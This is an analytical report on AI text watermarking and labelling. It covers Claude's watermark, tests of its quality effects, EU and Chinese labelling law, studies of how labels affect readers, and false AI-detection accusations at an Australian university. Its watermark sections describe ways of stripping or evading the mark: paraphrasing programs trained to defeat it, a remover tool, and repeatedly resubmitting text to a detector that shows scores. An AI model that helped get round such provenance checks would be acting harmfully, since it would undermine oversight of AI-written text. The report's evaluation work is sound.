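When a student asks Claude to correct the grammar in a 1,000-token essay, Claude returns the whole essay, but nearly every token is copied from the original. Suppose Claude had a real choice in 20 places, each between two equally good words. By the arithmetic for a one-layer SynthID-Text watermark, those 20 choices would move the essay's score about 0.16 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, which is too small a difference to detect.

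Now suppose the student wrote the essay in Spanish and asked Claude to translate it. The argument is still entirely the student's, but Claude chooses every word of the English version. If a quarter of those choices are evenly balanced and the rest are nearly forced, a 1,000-token translation will score about 2.2 standard deviations above average, and more layers would raise the score further. Another student could ask Claude for an argument, write it up in their own words and have no watermark in the essay.

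Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release drafted by a person could carry the mark if they used Claude to tidy or translate it. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note from the law firm Holland & Hart, made the same point about a brief that a lawyer wrote and had Claude proofread. The warning is right about translation, but the risk from proofreading depends on what the user asks for, and Claude often rewrites sentences when asked for a grammar check.

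Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* adds that even a correct detection can't show whether the person did something wrong. For example, translating with Claude may be acceptable to an employer but not to a language teacher.

### The reaction in August

According to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), Business Insider found dozens of posts from people who said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and interviewed four of them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* noted that some admitted they didn't want clients or schools to find out that AI had done their work. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen. Dozens of posts are weak evidence of mass cancellations, though only Anthropic has the cancellation figures.

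John Gruber, a technology blogger, made the fullest case against the watermark in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Anthropic had illustrated its method with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which Claude might finish with "grey" or "overcast", and said that the choice usually doesn't matter much to the reader. Gruber replied that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He wanted the best word every time and argued that sometimes favouring another word for the sake of the watermark must make the writing worse. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* also objected that an author could have many reasons to prefer one of the two words.

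Aaronson answered that Claude's text was already a random sample before anyone added a watermark. A non-distortionary watermark leaves each word's average probability unchanged, so it is as likely to push the model towards the better word as away from it.

This refutes the claim that a watermark must lower quality. Someone who thinks a model should never leave a word to chance is objecting to how language models normally write, with or without a watermark. But Aaronson's reply assumes that Anthropic uses the non-distortionary setting. Anthropic says that only the source of the randomness changes, which fits that setting, but the company has not published its configuration. Gruber was also right that Google's thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of prose quality, since few people would mark an answer down because it said "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better.

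Among other critics, some called the watermark useless because anyone could remove it, while others called it inescapable. A tool advertised as a watermark remover collected more than 10,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) within a week on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic says the watermark will probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, which is consistent with research on similar watermarks.

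### The test on two open models

Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University tested the claims about quality in September 2026. They couldn't use Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can get the same model's answers with the watermark on and off. Instead, they ran Google's published SynthID-Text code in its non-distortionary setting on two models anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

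Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first answer had a watermark. The second had none but started from the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, so any difference between the two came from the watermark. The third had no watermark and used a different seed, to show how much two ordinary answers differ by chance. The researchers did the same with 364 programming problems, taking ten samples per problem in each of the three setups.

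They decided in advance which differences would be too small to matter. Perplexity, measured with a third model, could change by up to 5 per cent. An AI judge, given each pair of answers in both orders and not told which had the watermark, could pick the watermarked one between 45 and 55 per cent of the time. The share of programs that passed their tests could change by up to five percentage points.

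| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: change from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: judge's win rate for watermarked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code: programs that passed, with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code: programs that passed, without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Detection of watermarked prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
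| Detection of watermarked prose, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUC for prose, full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUC for code, full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark made no more difference to prose than a new seed did. This is good evidence against Gruber's prediction, at least for differences that perplexity or an AI judge can detect. Both could miss a loss that only a careful reader would mind.

The results for code are less clear. Gemma's programs were as good with the watermark as without it. Llama's pass rate fell by 3.1 points, a drop too large to attribute to chance, and the margin of error extended just past the five-point limit. The non-distortionary guarantee doesn't rule this out, since a particular key may happen to work badly for a model's code. Some critics of Claude's watermark may have had a different method in mind, such as the green-list watermark, which made programs fail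 more often in an earlier study when it was applied to every token.

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector missed 61 per cent of watermarked answers at 200 tokens, the length at which the EU's code starts to require a mark. At 400 tokens it still missed more than 40 per cent. On code it did barely better than guessing. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so they contained no mark to detect.

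Aaronson had told a reader of his blog that most code should leave plenty of room for a watermark, since programmers can name variables and order steps in many ways. The test results don't support this, but the test used short exercises, and fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. A detector might find enough evidence across the files of a large project.

These figures describe the published method on two small models. Claude is a much larger model, and Anthropic may apply the watermark more strongly or score it with a better detector than the plain average used here. Anthropic may also switch the watermark off where the model has little choice of words. Its post says that the watermark "isn't applied" where the output has to be exact, which could mean that there is a cut-off or just that a watermark has no effect when only one word will do. If there is a cut-off,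 much of Claude's code may carry no watermark, and customers would have no way to know.

### What would settle each claim

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims by the evidence that would settle them. The table applies their scheme to Claude.

| Critics' claim | Anthropic's position | Evidence that would settle it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watermark makes answers worse, especially code | It has no practical effect on quality or content | Answers from the same Claude model with the watermark on and off | Anthropic |
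| It hides characters in the text or adds to the bill | It adds no characters and no tokens | An inspection of the text and the token counts | Anyone |
| It is too easy, or impossible, to remove | It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Standard editing tests on Anthropic's detector | Anthropic, by giving testers access |
| It will implicate people who wrote their own text | It can't tell writing from heavy editing | Detector results on human writing that Claude edited, with error rates | Anthropic, and then outside testers |
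| It secretly identifies users | It carries no identifying information | An audit of how Anthropic assigns its keys | An independent auditor with access to the keys |

Inspections of Claude's text so far support Anthropic's position on hidden characters. The results are mildly reassuring about the company's honesty, but users learn nothing from them about the keys.

Privacy is the hardest claim to settle because a watermark can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a provider gave every customer a different key. If one customer's memo leaked, the provider could test it against all the keys to find the match. To an outsider, the memo would look like any other text from the model. Each additional key adds a chance of a false match, so the provider would need a strict threshold and therefore a long memo. Some watermarks can also carry a short message, such as an account number.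 The published version of SynthID-Text can't, but a provider could modify it to do so.

A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether Anthropic could use its keys to find accounts that resell access to Claude in China. Aaronson replied that a watermark could at least record which model wrote the text and perhaps a few more bits of information. This exchange isn't evidence that Anthropic uses its keys this way, and the company denies that the watermark or the key could reveal anything about a user. But studying Claude's text can't prove or disprove the accusation, even if Anthropic releases more of it. Somebody would have to check how many keys exist, who holds them and whether any belong to particular customers.

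### Five requirements

Nemecek and colleagues blame the August uproar on this lack of evidence more than on public ignorance, since people who can't check a company's assurances will tend to assume the worst. They propose five remedies:

- The provider releases matched answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of only yes or no.
- It discloses its settings, including any cut-off and the share of each type of output that falls below it.
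- Accredited auditors inspect the keys. The provider also publishes the detector's error rates, and people can dispute a result without depending on the provider alone.
- Everyone tests watermarks by the same protocol, with separate results for different languages and types of content.
- Providers agree on a common way to submit a text and get a scored answer from each company's detector.

Anthropic could do the first two by itself, and they should take little work, since Nemecek and colleagues describe the watermark as something a provider can turn on or off with a configuration flag. But if a detector shows its score, someone who wanted to remove the watermark could change a few words, resubmit the text and repeat until the score was low enough. The researchers suggest, as an option, showing scores only to accredited testers, which would avoid most of this risk.

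The EU's code partly addresses the last three. A national regulator could use its inspection power to ask Anthropic how it assigns its keys, but the regulator would not have to publish the answer. The code's rules on making detectors work together should help establish a common way to submit a text, but the code does not include a common test protocol.

*Watermarking* (October 2026) suggests that an auditor could use conformal calibration to limit a detector's errors. In the usual form of this technique, the auditor scores a large set of texts known to be unmarked and another known to be marked, then ranks a new text's score within each. If only 9 of 999 unmarked texts score as high as the new one, an unmarked text would do so about 1 per cent of the time. The ranking among marked texts shows how unusual the score would be for a marked text. A regulator could then choose one limit for wrongly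 attributing a text to a provider and another for wrongly ruling the provider out. These limits hold only if the sample texts resemble the ones people later submit, so the paper ties the limits to specified kinds of editing.

### Written rules for different requests

Anthropic applies its watermark to every kind of request, including the editing that the AI Act partly exempts. In October, *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) proposed that providers instead decide for each request whether to watermark the response, following a "constitution" of rules they write in plain language.

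Their example has five rules. Light editing gets no watermark. Requests prone to misuse get one that is hard to remove, even if the writing suffers a little. High-stakes advice, questions with one right answer and everything else get a gentler watermark. Before launch, an AI agent reads the rules, tests settings on ten sample prompts per rule and adjusts the settings based on the results. After launch, a smaller model matches each incoming request to a rule.

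The researchers tested this on 500 new prompts, 100 for each rule, using a green-list watermark and the open model Qwen3-32B. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector found 97.5 per cent of the watermarked answers, compared with 92.5 per cent for the better of two fixed settings. The system exempted all 100 editing requests, while both fixed settings watermarked them all.

The detector fell well short of the goal that matters most for misuse, which required it to catch at least half of the watermarked answers after they had been paraphrased. It caught 17.0 per cent after one paraphrasing program and 13.8 per cent after another that was trained to defeat this watermark. The best results for a fixed setting were 8.6 and 2.8 per cent. The system recorded the target as unmet and labelled the setting "best-effort", leaving the provider to decide whether to use it. An auditor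 could use a record like that to see that the company knew about the weakness before launch.

The scheme also depends heavily on the model that sorts the requests. When Aremu and colleagues used a weaker model, its decisions on whether to watermark matched the rules only 75 per cent of the time, mostly because it watermarked editing requests against the rules. The better model took a median of 2.5 seconds per request, a noticeable wait in a chat. The detector also had to know which settings the system had used for each text, which somebody checking an anonymous essay wouldn't know.

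An exemption for editing would help the student who only wanted a grammar check. It would also create an obvious way round the watermark, because people could generate a text elsewhere and ask for it back with small improvements. One of the prompts the system exempted was a request to rewrite a medical disclaimer to make it more readable. It is doubtful that the AI Act's exemption for standard editing covers such a rewrite.

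### Looking for the watermark without the key

In November, Desyatirikov (2026), an outsider, published *Watermark Claims Under Test*, the first substantial test of Claude's watermark on Claude itself. The test relied on a property of SynthID-Text, which biases a choice in the same direction whenever the same tokens come before it. He asked Claude to write a sentence ending in a number and then add one of four fruits, using ten different openings and nine different numbers. If the number shifted the choice of fruit in the same direction whatever the opening, a watermark could be the reason.

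In September he tried a published version of this test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. He ran ten variations and detected no watermark. Experiments on a small open model suggested a possible explanation. SynthID-Text doesn't mark repeated contexts, and a provider's software might count the user's prompt as part of the text. A number that Claude copied from the prompt would then count as a repeated context, so the fruit after it would not be marked. The test could therefore miss a watermark that was working in the rest of Claude's output.

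Desyatirikov therefore showed Claude a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without the spaces, which produced a new run of tokens. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the share of answers with the favourite fruit now differed by 57 percentage points between the highest and lowest final digits. The difference was 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic yet listed as watermarked.

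Under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, this result was inconclusive, although it looked like success. Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests, and some digits more often than others. He also found that an open model with no watermark could show a difference of 59 points, apparently because it associated certain digits with certain fruits.

Anthropic's gradual extension of the watermark to older models provided better evidence. By 8 November Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked, and Desyatirikov sent it the same prompts again. The difference rose from 12 points to 47, with no refusals, and the digits shifted the choice of fruit in much the same way as on Fable. Two newer models showed a similar pattern. The main statistic for Sonnet 5 fell just short of his threshold, so that verdict was also formally inconclusive. But an existing bias in the model can't easily explain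 a pattern that appeared between September and November, and he considers a watermark with keys shared across models the most plausible explanation.

Desyatirikov found no such shift in Haiku 4.5, although he understood Anthropic to list that model as watermarked. On 10 November, Anthropic's table had one tick for Haiku 4.5 and three for Sonnet 5, so the rollout to Haiku 4.5 was incomplete and may not have reached its text.

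Outsiders might also learn a little about privacy from the same test. If two customers ran it and got clearly different patterns from the same model, they would have reason to suspect that the provider had given them separate keys. Matching patterns would be weaker evidence of a shared key, since the provider could still give special keys to a few accounts it wanted to watch. Ruling that out would require the audit that Nemecek and colleagues asked for, and no such audit of Claude's keys is publicly known.

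Desyatirikov has asked Anthropic for access to the detector, which would show directly whether the responses carry a mark. Most people still can't test for a mark, as Stellman (2026) pointed out on 20 November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. A university can apply to use the detector, but individual students can't, so a student accused because of a detector result would have to rely on the university or Anthropic to check it.

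## Visible labels on published text under EU and Chinese rules

Few people can test a text for Claude's watermark, so most readers will learn that a model wrote something only if the publisher tells them. In the EU, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI use in some texts since 2 August 2026. China's broader rules, in force since September 2025, place most of the duties on AI services and online platforms.

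### Which texts need a label in the EU

Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt, such as an automated police warning about a terrorist threat.

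Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), a text is published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. A consultant's advice to a client and a page on a company's internal network do not count as published. The text must communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. "Public interest" covers politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might want to debate.

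The rule covers much more than news. The Commission's examples include a listed company's reports for investors, a weather institute's storm warning on social media and a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. Fantasy novels don't need a label, and product descriptions need one only if they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability. Someone who posts AI-written political comments in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer and doesn't have to label them, which exempts a lot of what people read on social media.

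### What counts as review

In a human review, someone who knows the subject examines the substance of the text, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. A spelling check, editing by a second AI system, or an editorial policy that nobody applies is not enough.

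DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that reviewers need enough time and information to judge the text, and that a sign-off from someone who can't realistically reject it doesn't count. The firm points out that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemption means.

Reviewed text can go without a label only if a person or organisation holds ultimate legal responsibility for the publication and readers can find out who that is and how to contact them. These details can go on a website's legal page, but a label can't, because the Commission doesn't accept disclosures that readers could easily miss.

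### What Section 2 of the code requires

Publishers that sign Section 2 of the European Commission's code agree to use a label whose main element is the letters "AI", or the equivalent in another language where national law requires it. They can use a free EU icon or design their own. On a text, the label can go at the top, near the headline or in a publication note at the beginning, as long as readers can see it without clicking. If AI produced only part of the text, the publisher may label just that part. For single words and short phrases, a notice in the interface is enough.

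Signatories must also document how they label, make the relevant staff aware of the rules, and correct missing labels when someone submits a well-founded report.

Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures to use the exemption. Other signatories need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describes the staff and procedures for review. They do not have to record each review, so a research centre could have a sound policy for its blog but no evidence that anyone had read a particular post.

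### An automated summary and a reviewed article

Suppose a regional newspaper's website uses a model to write a short summary above each reporter's article, and nobody reads the summaries before they appear. If an article is about a town council's decision to close a library, the newspaper has to label the summary, for example with the EU icon marked "AI generated" beside it, but not the reporter's article underneath.

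A watermark from the model's provider would not be enough, because readers must be able to see the disclosure without special tools. The newspaper is legally responsible for everything on its site, but the Act exempts text only if someone has also reviewed it, and nobody reviewed this summary. The code is confusing here because it defines the texts that need labels as those with no review "and" no responsible person. Read literally, that means the summary would not need a label, but a voluntary code can't change the Act's requirements.

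Article 50(4) would not apply if a reader had instead asked a chatbot to summarise the same article and only that reader could see the answer.

Suppose a reporter at the newspaper has a model draft an article about hospital waiting times. An editor who covers health checks the figures against the official statistics, rewrites a misleading paragraph and approves the article. The publishing company takes responsibility for it. The article needs no label, even if the model wrote 90% of the words.

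If a model later rewrites the approved article automatically for the newspaper's phone app, the exemption lapses and the new version needs a label until somebody reviews it. The guidelines refer to "substantive" changes, so an automatic comma correction should not end the exemption. The Commission exempts an AI-supported translation if a person has reviewed it, which implies that a newspaper using AI to translate its articles into ten languages needs competent reviewers for all ten or labels on the translations it can't check.

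### China's visible and hidden labels

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) and a mandatory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to add two kinds of label.

Services such as chatbots and writing tools must add a visible label at the beginning, end or middle of the text, or show a notice in the interface. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a written label on the text must mention AI and state that the content is generated or synthesised, but a superscript "AI" is also acceptable.

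The hidden label goes in a file's metadata, in a field called "AIGC". It records whether AI generated the content, which service did so and a unique number for that item. If the service keeps a record of who requested each item, someone could use the number to identify the user.

A service may provide output without the visible label if the user asks for it and the service's terms clearly explain that the user is then responsible for labelling. The service must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform must declare it, and the measures forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels.

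Platforms have to check what users upload and add a notice that depends on what they find.

| What the platform finds | What its notice tells readers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

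These categories work poorly for plain text. A paragraph pasted into a post has no file metadata, so the platform can't confirm its origin. Even if the user admits using a chatbot, the post gets only the "may be" notice. If the user says nothing, the platform has to look for a leftover label or guess from the writing. The standard permits watermarks in the content itself but does not require them.

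A visible label at the end of a chatbot's answer can be copied along with the text, though the user can easily delete it. A notice at the bottom of the chat window is not copied with the answer. The measures require a visible label in files that users download, reproduce or export, but it is unclear whether text copied to a clipboard counts as a file.

Even when files carry marks, platforms often fail to act on them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this in the EU by uploading AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and they commonly removed those signals afterwards. The study did not cover text, for which platforms would have even less information to rely on.

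| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the visible label | The publisher | The AI service and the platform; users must declare what they post |
| Which text it covers | Published text on matters of public interest | Text from services that could confuse or mislead the public |
| Text that an editor has reviewed | Exempt, if someone holds editorial responsibility | No exemption in the measures |
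| Hidden mark in plain text | A watermark in texts over 200 tokens, under the code | Optional |

The newspaper's reviewed article needs no label in the EU, but to post it on a Chinese platform, the newspaper would have to declare that AI had generated it, however carefully the editor had checked the facts. The EU also has no close equivalent, for text, to the duty that China places on platforms. Its Digital Services Act lists labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but only for images, audio and video.

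California's AI Transparency Act, which does not cover text, requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce and to offer a free tool for detecting them.

### Enforcement so far

Chinese regulators began enforcing the rules within months. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's update for November and December, lists missing visible and hidden labels among the problems the Cyberspace Administration of China was tackling. TechNode (2026) reported in February that a campaign against unlabelled AI content had led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items.

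In April the regulators also punished the makers of the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for creating AI characters and stories, according to China Daily. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) adds that they issued warnings, ordered the companies to fix the problems and penalised the individuals responsible.

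In September, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported a much larger total, with action against more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. But these figures covered many kinds of AI misuse, including impersonation and content harmful to children.

It is hard to tell from these figures how well the labelling rules work, because the February campaign also covered invented news and impersonation of public figures. The total does not show how many accounts were penalised only for a missing label, or how many of the items were text. If the penalised accounts posted all the removed items, they averaged about 40 each, which would suggest that regulators mostly caught people posting in bulk.

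A missing label could also give officials an easy reason to remove a post they already disliked. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) describes action in May against independent accounts that posted about politics and other sensitive topics. The regulator accused them of omitting AI labels and not citing sources for information about current affairs.

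In the EU, deployers as well as providers face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. But the labelling duty has applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how strictly regulators will enforce it.

### What labels do to readers

The best experiment on labels for AI-generated text found that they did almost nothing to make readers more careful about what they believe. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no author.

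The messages moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label increased this effect by only 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, a label might have removed at most a little under a fifth of the effect. Participants had noticed the labels, since 92 per cent of those who saw one believed it. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

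Support moved 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant overall. Among older participants, the difference was 3.13 points and significant. The comparison with no label matters more for a labelling law, because human writing is normally unlabelled.

These results may not hold for a false story about an election in 2026. Gallegos and colleagues ran their study in 2024, when people had less experience of AI. They chose policies on which few people had strong views, and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. Calling the model an "expert" may also have made the label more reassuring than a plain "AI" label.

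In another online experiment, reported in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people read informational texts marked as AI-produced and 391 read texts with no stated source. Average trustworthiness was 5.21 with the AI label and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations that fell just short of statistical significance. The differences in interest, understanding, willingness to share and intention to act on the information were even smaller.

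Studies of news have found similar results, with exceptions. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found that most of the comparable results showed no difference between news attributed to AI and to journalists. Only ten of the studies tested explicit disclosure, and those mostly found no effect or one that varied with the circumstances. Readers seemed more sceptical when a disclosure suggested that the whole process was automatic and nobody was accountable.

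Some experiments do find drawbacks to disclosing AI use. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory.

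These findings can be reconciled because trusting an author is different from believing a text. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) cites a study in which readers found articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy but still rated them accurate and fair. A label may therefore hurt a publisher's reputation somewhat without making readers much harder to persuade. That would serve both publishers and readers poorly, although labels can still help people who want to know what they are reading.

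Research summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* found that long disclosures explaining how a newsroom used and supervised AI led more readers to check sources but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred detail. The lost subscriptions give publishers a reason to keep labels short, but the extra checking may be the most useful effect for the public that any of these studies found.

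### The tests behind the EU icon

The EU tested its icon designs on users in several member states. People noticed all the designs easily, but they did significantly better with those that added a word such as "modified", which made it clearer what AI had done. The code therefore includes one icon marked "AI generated", another marked "AI modified", and a basic version that publishers can combine with their own wording.

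The code gives no sample size or effect size for these tests, but states that the method and findings will be published. The tests also covered trust and whether content seemed authentic, but the results in the code are mainly about whether people noticed and understood the icon, and don't show whether the icon changes what people believe.

The icon also doesn't show whether the text was adequately reviewed, which may matter most to a reader. The law exempts reviewed text, so it requires a label only when the text lacks adequate review or a responsible publisher. Readers can't tell this from the words "AI generated", particularly if careful publishers choose to label their reviewed articles too. "AI generated, not checked by an editor" would be more informative, and the studies of news suggest that readers do respond to signs of missing oversight. Publishers can add such wording voluntarily,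 but few have a reason to disclose that nobody checked their work.

### Whether the exemption invites token review

Under the guidelines, a publisher can't avoid labels by having an employee glance at each article and click "approve". But a regulator would have trouble proving that this happened, since the code doesn't require a record of each review. Errors in the article would be some evidence of a poor check, although good editors miss errors too.

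The case for the exemption is that who takes responsibility for a text matters more to readers than which tool produced it. If an article wrongly accuses a councillor of taking bribes, the councillor needs somebody to correct it and perhaps pay damages, whether a person or a model wrote it. A rule that ignored review would also put the same label on a checked article and on the output of an unsupervised website. Publishers would then have less reason to pay for checking, and readers would soon ignore the label.

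This is a convincing reason to exempt text that someone has actually reviewed, but a weaker reason to take the publisher's word that they did, because a publisher can accept legal responsibility for an article nobody has read. Legal responsibility also deters carelessness only when the publisher is likely to face consequences for a mistake. A newspaper with a reputation and assets has a lot to lose from a false accusation, but a small website that publishes vague, slightly wrong health advice may never hear from the people it misled.

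The code requires publishers without existing editorial procedures to describe the staff they assign to review, which can help regulators spot inadequate review. If a website publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and has one reviewer working eight hours, that reviewer has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each article, too little to read most of them properly, let alone check the facts. These staffing descriptions would expose the worst cases, but not a publisher that has enough reviewers who don't do the work.

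A short record of who approved each text, when, and which version they saw would close much of that gap. It would also show whether a model had changed the text after approval. Many publishing systems already store most of this, so the cost should be small. The strongest objection is press freedom, since a government could misuse records of editorial decisions to pressure journalists. That is a good reason to leave news organisations under their existing rules, but it hardly applies to a listed company's investor reports, for which the code could reasonably have required records.

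## AI-text detectors as evidence against students at the Australian Catholic University

A teacher marking an essay usually has no label or watermark to check, so many universities bought forensic detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. In October 2025 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that the Australian Catholic University (ACU) had relied on one to accuse students who had done nothing wrong.

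### The cases of 2024

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, released an AI detector in April 2023. The detector shows staff what percentage of an essay it attributes to a model and highlights the suspect passages. Two weeks later, ACU (2023) told its staff that false positives seemed "relatively rare" and that missed AI text seemed "more common". Staff could use the score as a first flag but not as the only evidence for an allegation. In May, ACU's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* (2023) advised "extreme caution" with scores below 20 per cent, where Turnitin had found more false positives.

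Citing internal documents, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reported that ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, and that about 90 per cent of the referrals concerned AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

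These numbers don't fit together well. If there were 6,000 referrals, 5,400 of them about AI, and ACU dismissed 1,500, then even if every dismissed case concerned AI, so would 3,900 of the remaining 4,500, or 87 per cent instead of half. The documents may overstate the total, or many referrals may have ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused, and outsiders can't work it out from these figures.

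The students Bergin interviewed said ACU contacted them at the end of the semester, gave them little time to respond and took months to clear them. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get one.

In practice, the students had to prove their innocence. ACU's integrity officers asked them for handwritten and typed notes and for their internet search histories. Broadley said the university no longer does this. A paramedic student whose essay Turnitin had scored as 84 per cent AI-written sent in dozens of pages. When he asked for the university's evidence beyond the Turnitin report, ACU sent him his essay again, without the highlighting.

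Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case based only on Turnitin's score. That is hard to reconcile with the paramedic's case, or with emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. ACU may have dismissed such cases as soon as an investigator looked at them, but by then the student could have been waiting for weeks. The university had written a sensible rule in 2023, but apparently nobody checked referrals against it before accusing students.

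ACU had known about problems with the detector for more than a year when it announced, on 12 March 2025, a pilot that would switch it off from 17 March (ACU, 2025). *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the training company CAQA, gives reasons including doubts about the detector's reliability, AI text it missed and its lack of transparency to students.

### How forensic detectors work

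One family of detectors measures how predictable a text is to a language model, usually by calculating its perplexity from the probability the model gives to each token in turn. Perplexity is 1 divided by the *n*th root of the product of those probabilities, where *n* is the number of tokens. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 50, 40, 50 and 40 per cent, the perplexity is about 2.2, roughly the same as for a choice between two equally likely words each time. For 50, 1, 20 and 4 per cent, it is about 12.6. Models tend to write text with low perplexity because they mostly pick likely tokens, and people who write plainly tend to do the same.

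More elaborate versions try to correct for this. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) describes DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and checks how they affect its probability. These changes tend to lower the probability of a model's own writing, but not of human writing. Another tool, Binoculars, compares how two models rate the same text, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025).

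The other family consists of trained classifiers, which learn the differences from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built several for *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had language models rewrite abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed. They then trained RoBERTa, the model OpenAI had used to detect GPT-2's output, on 3,164 originals and as many rewrites. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of human abstracts not used in training. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are also trained classifiers, though their makers keep the details private.

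Turnitin scores individual sentences and groups of sentences. According to the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, the scores must together reach a confidence threshold of 98 per cent before the tool flags the text. Staff could easily misread this as a 98 per cent chance that a flagged student cheated. That chance also depends on how common cheating is in the class and which uses of AI the lecturer allowed, which its scores don't account for. The University of Melbourne was still seeking the tool's true-positive and false-positive rates when it wrote the advice.

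### Non-native writers and the detectors of 2023

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5 per cent of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

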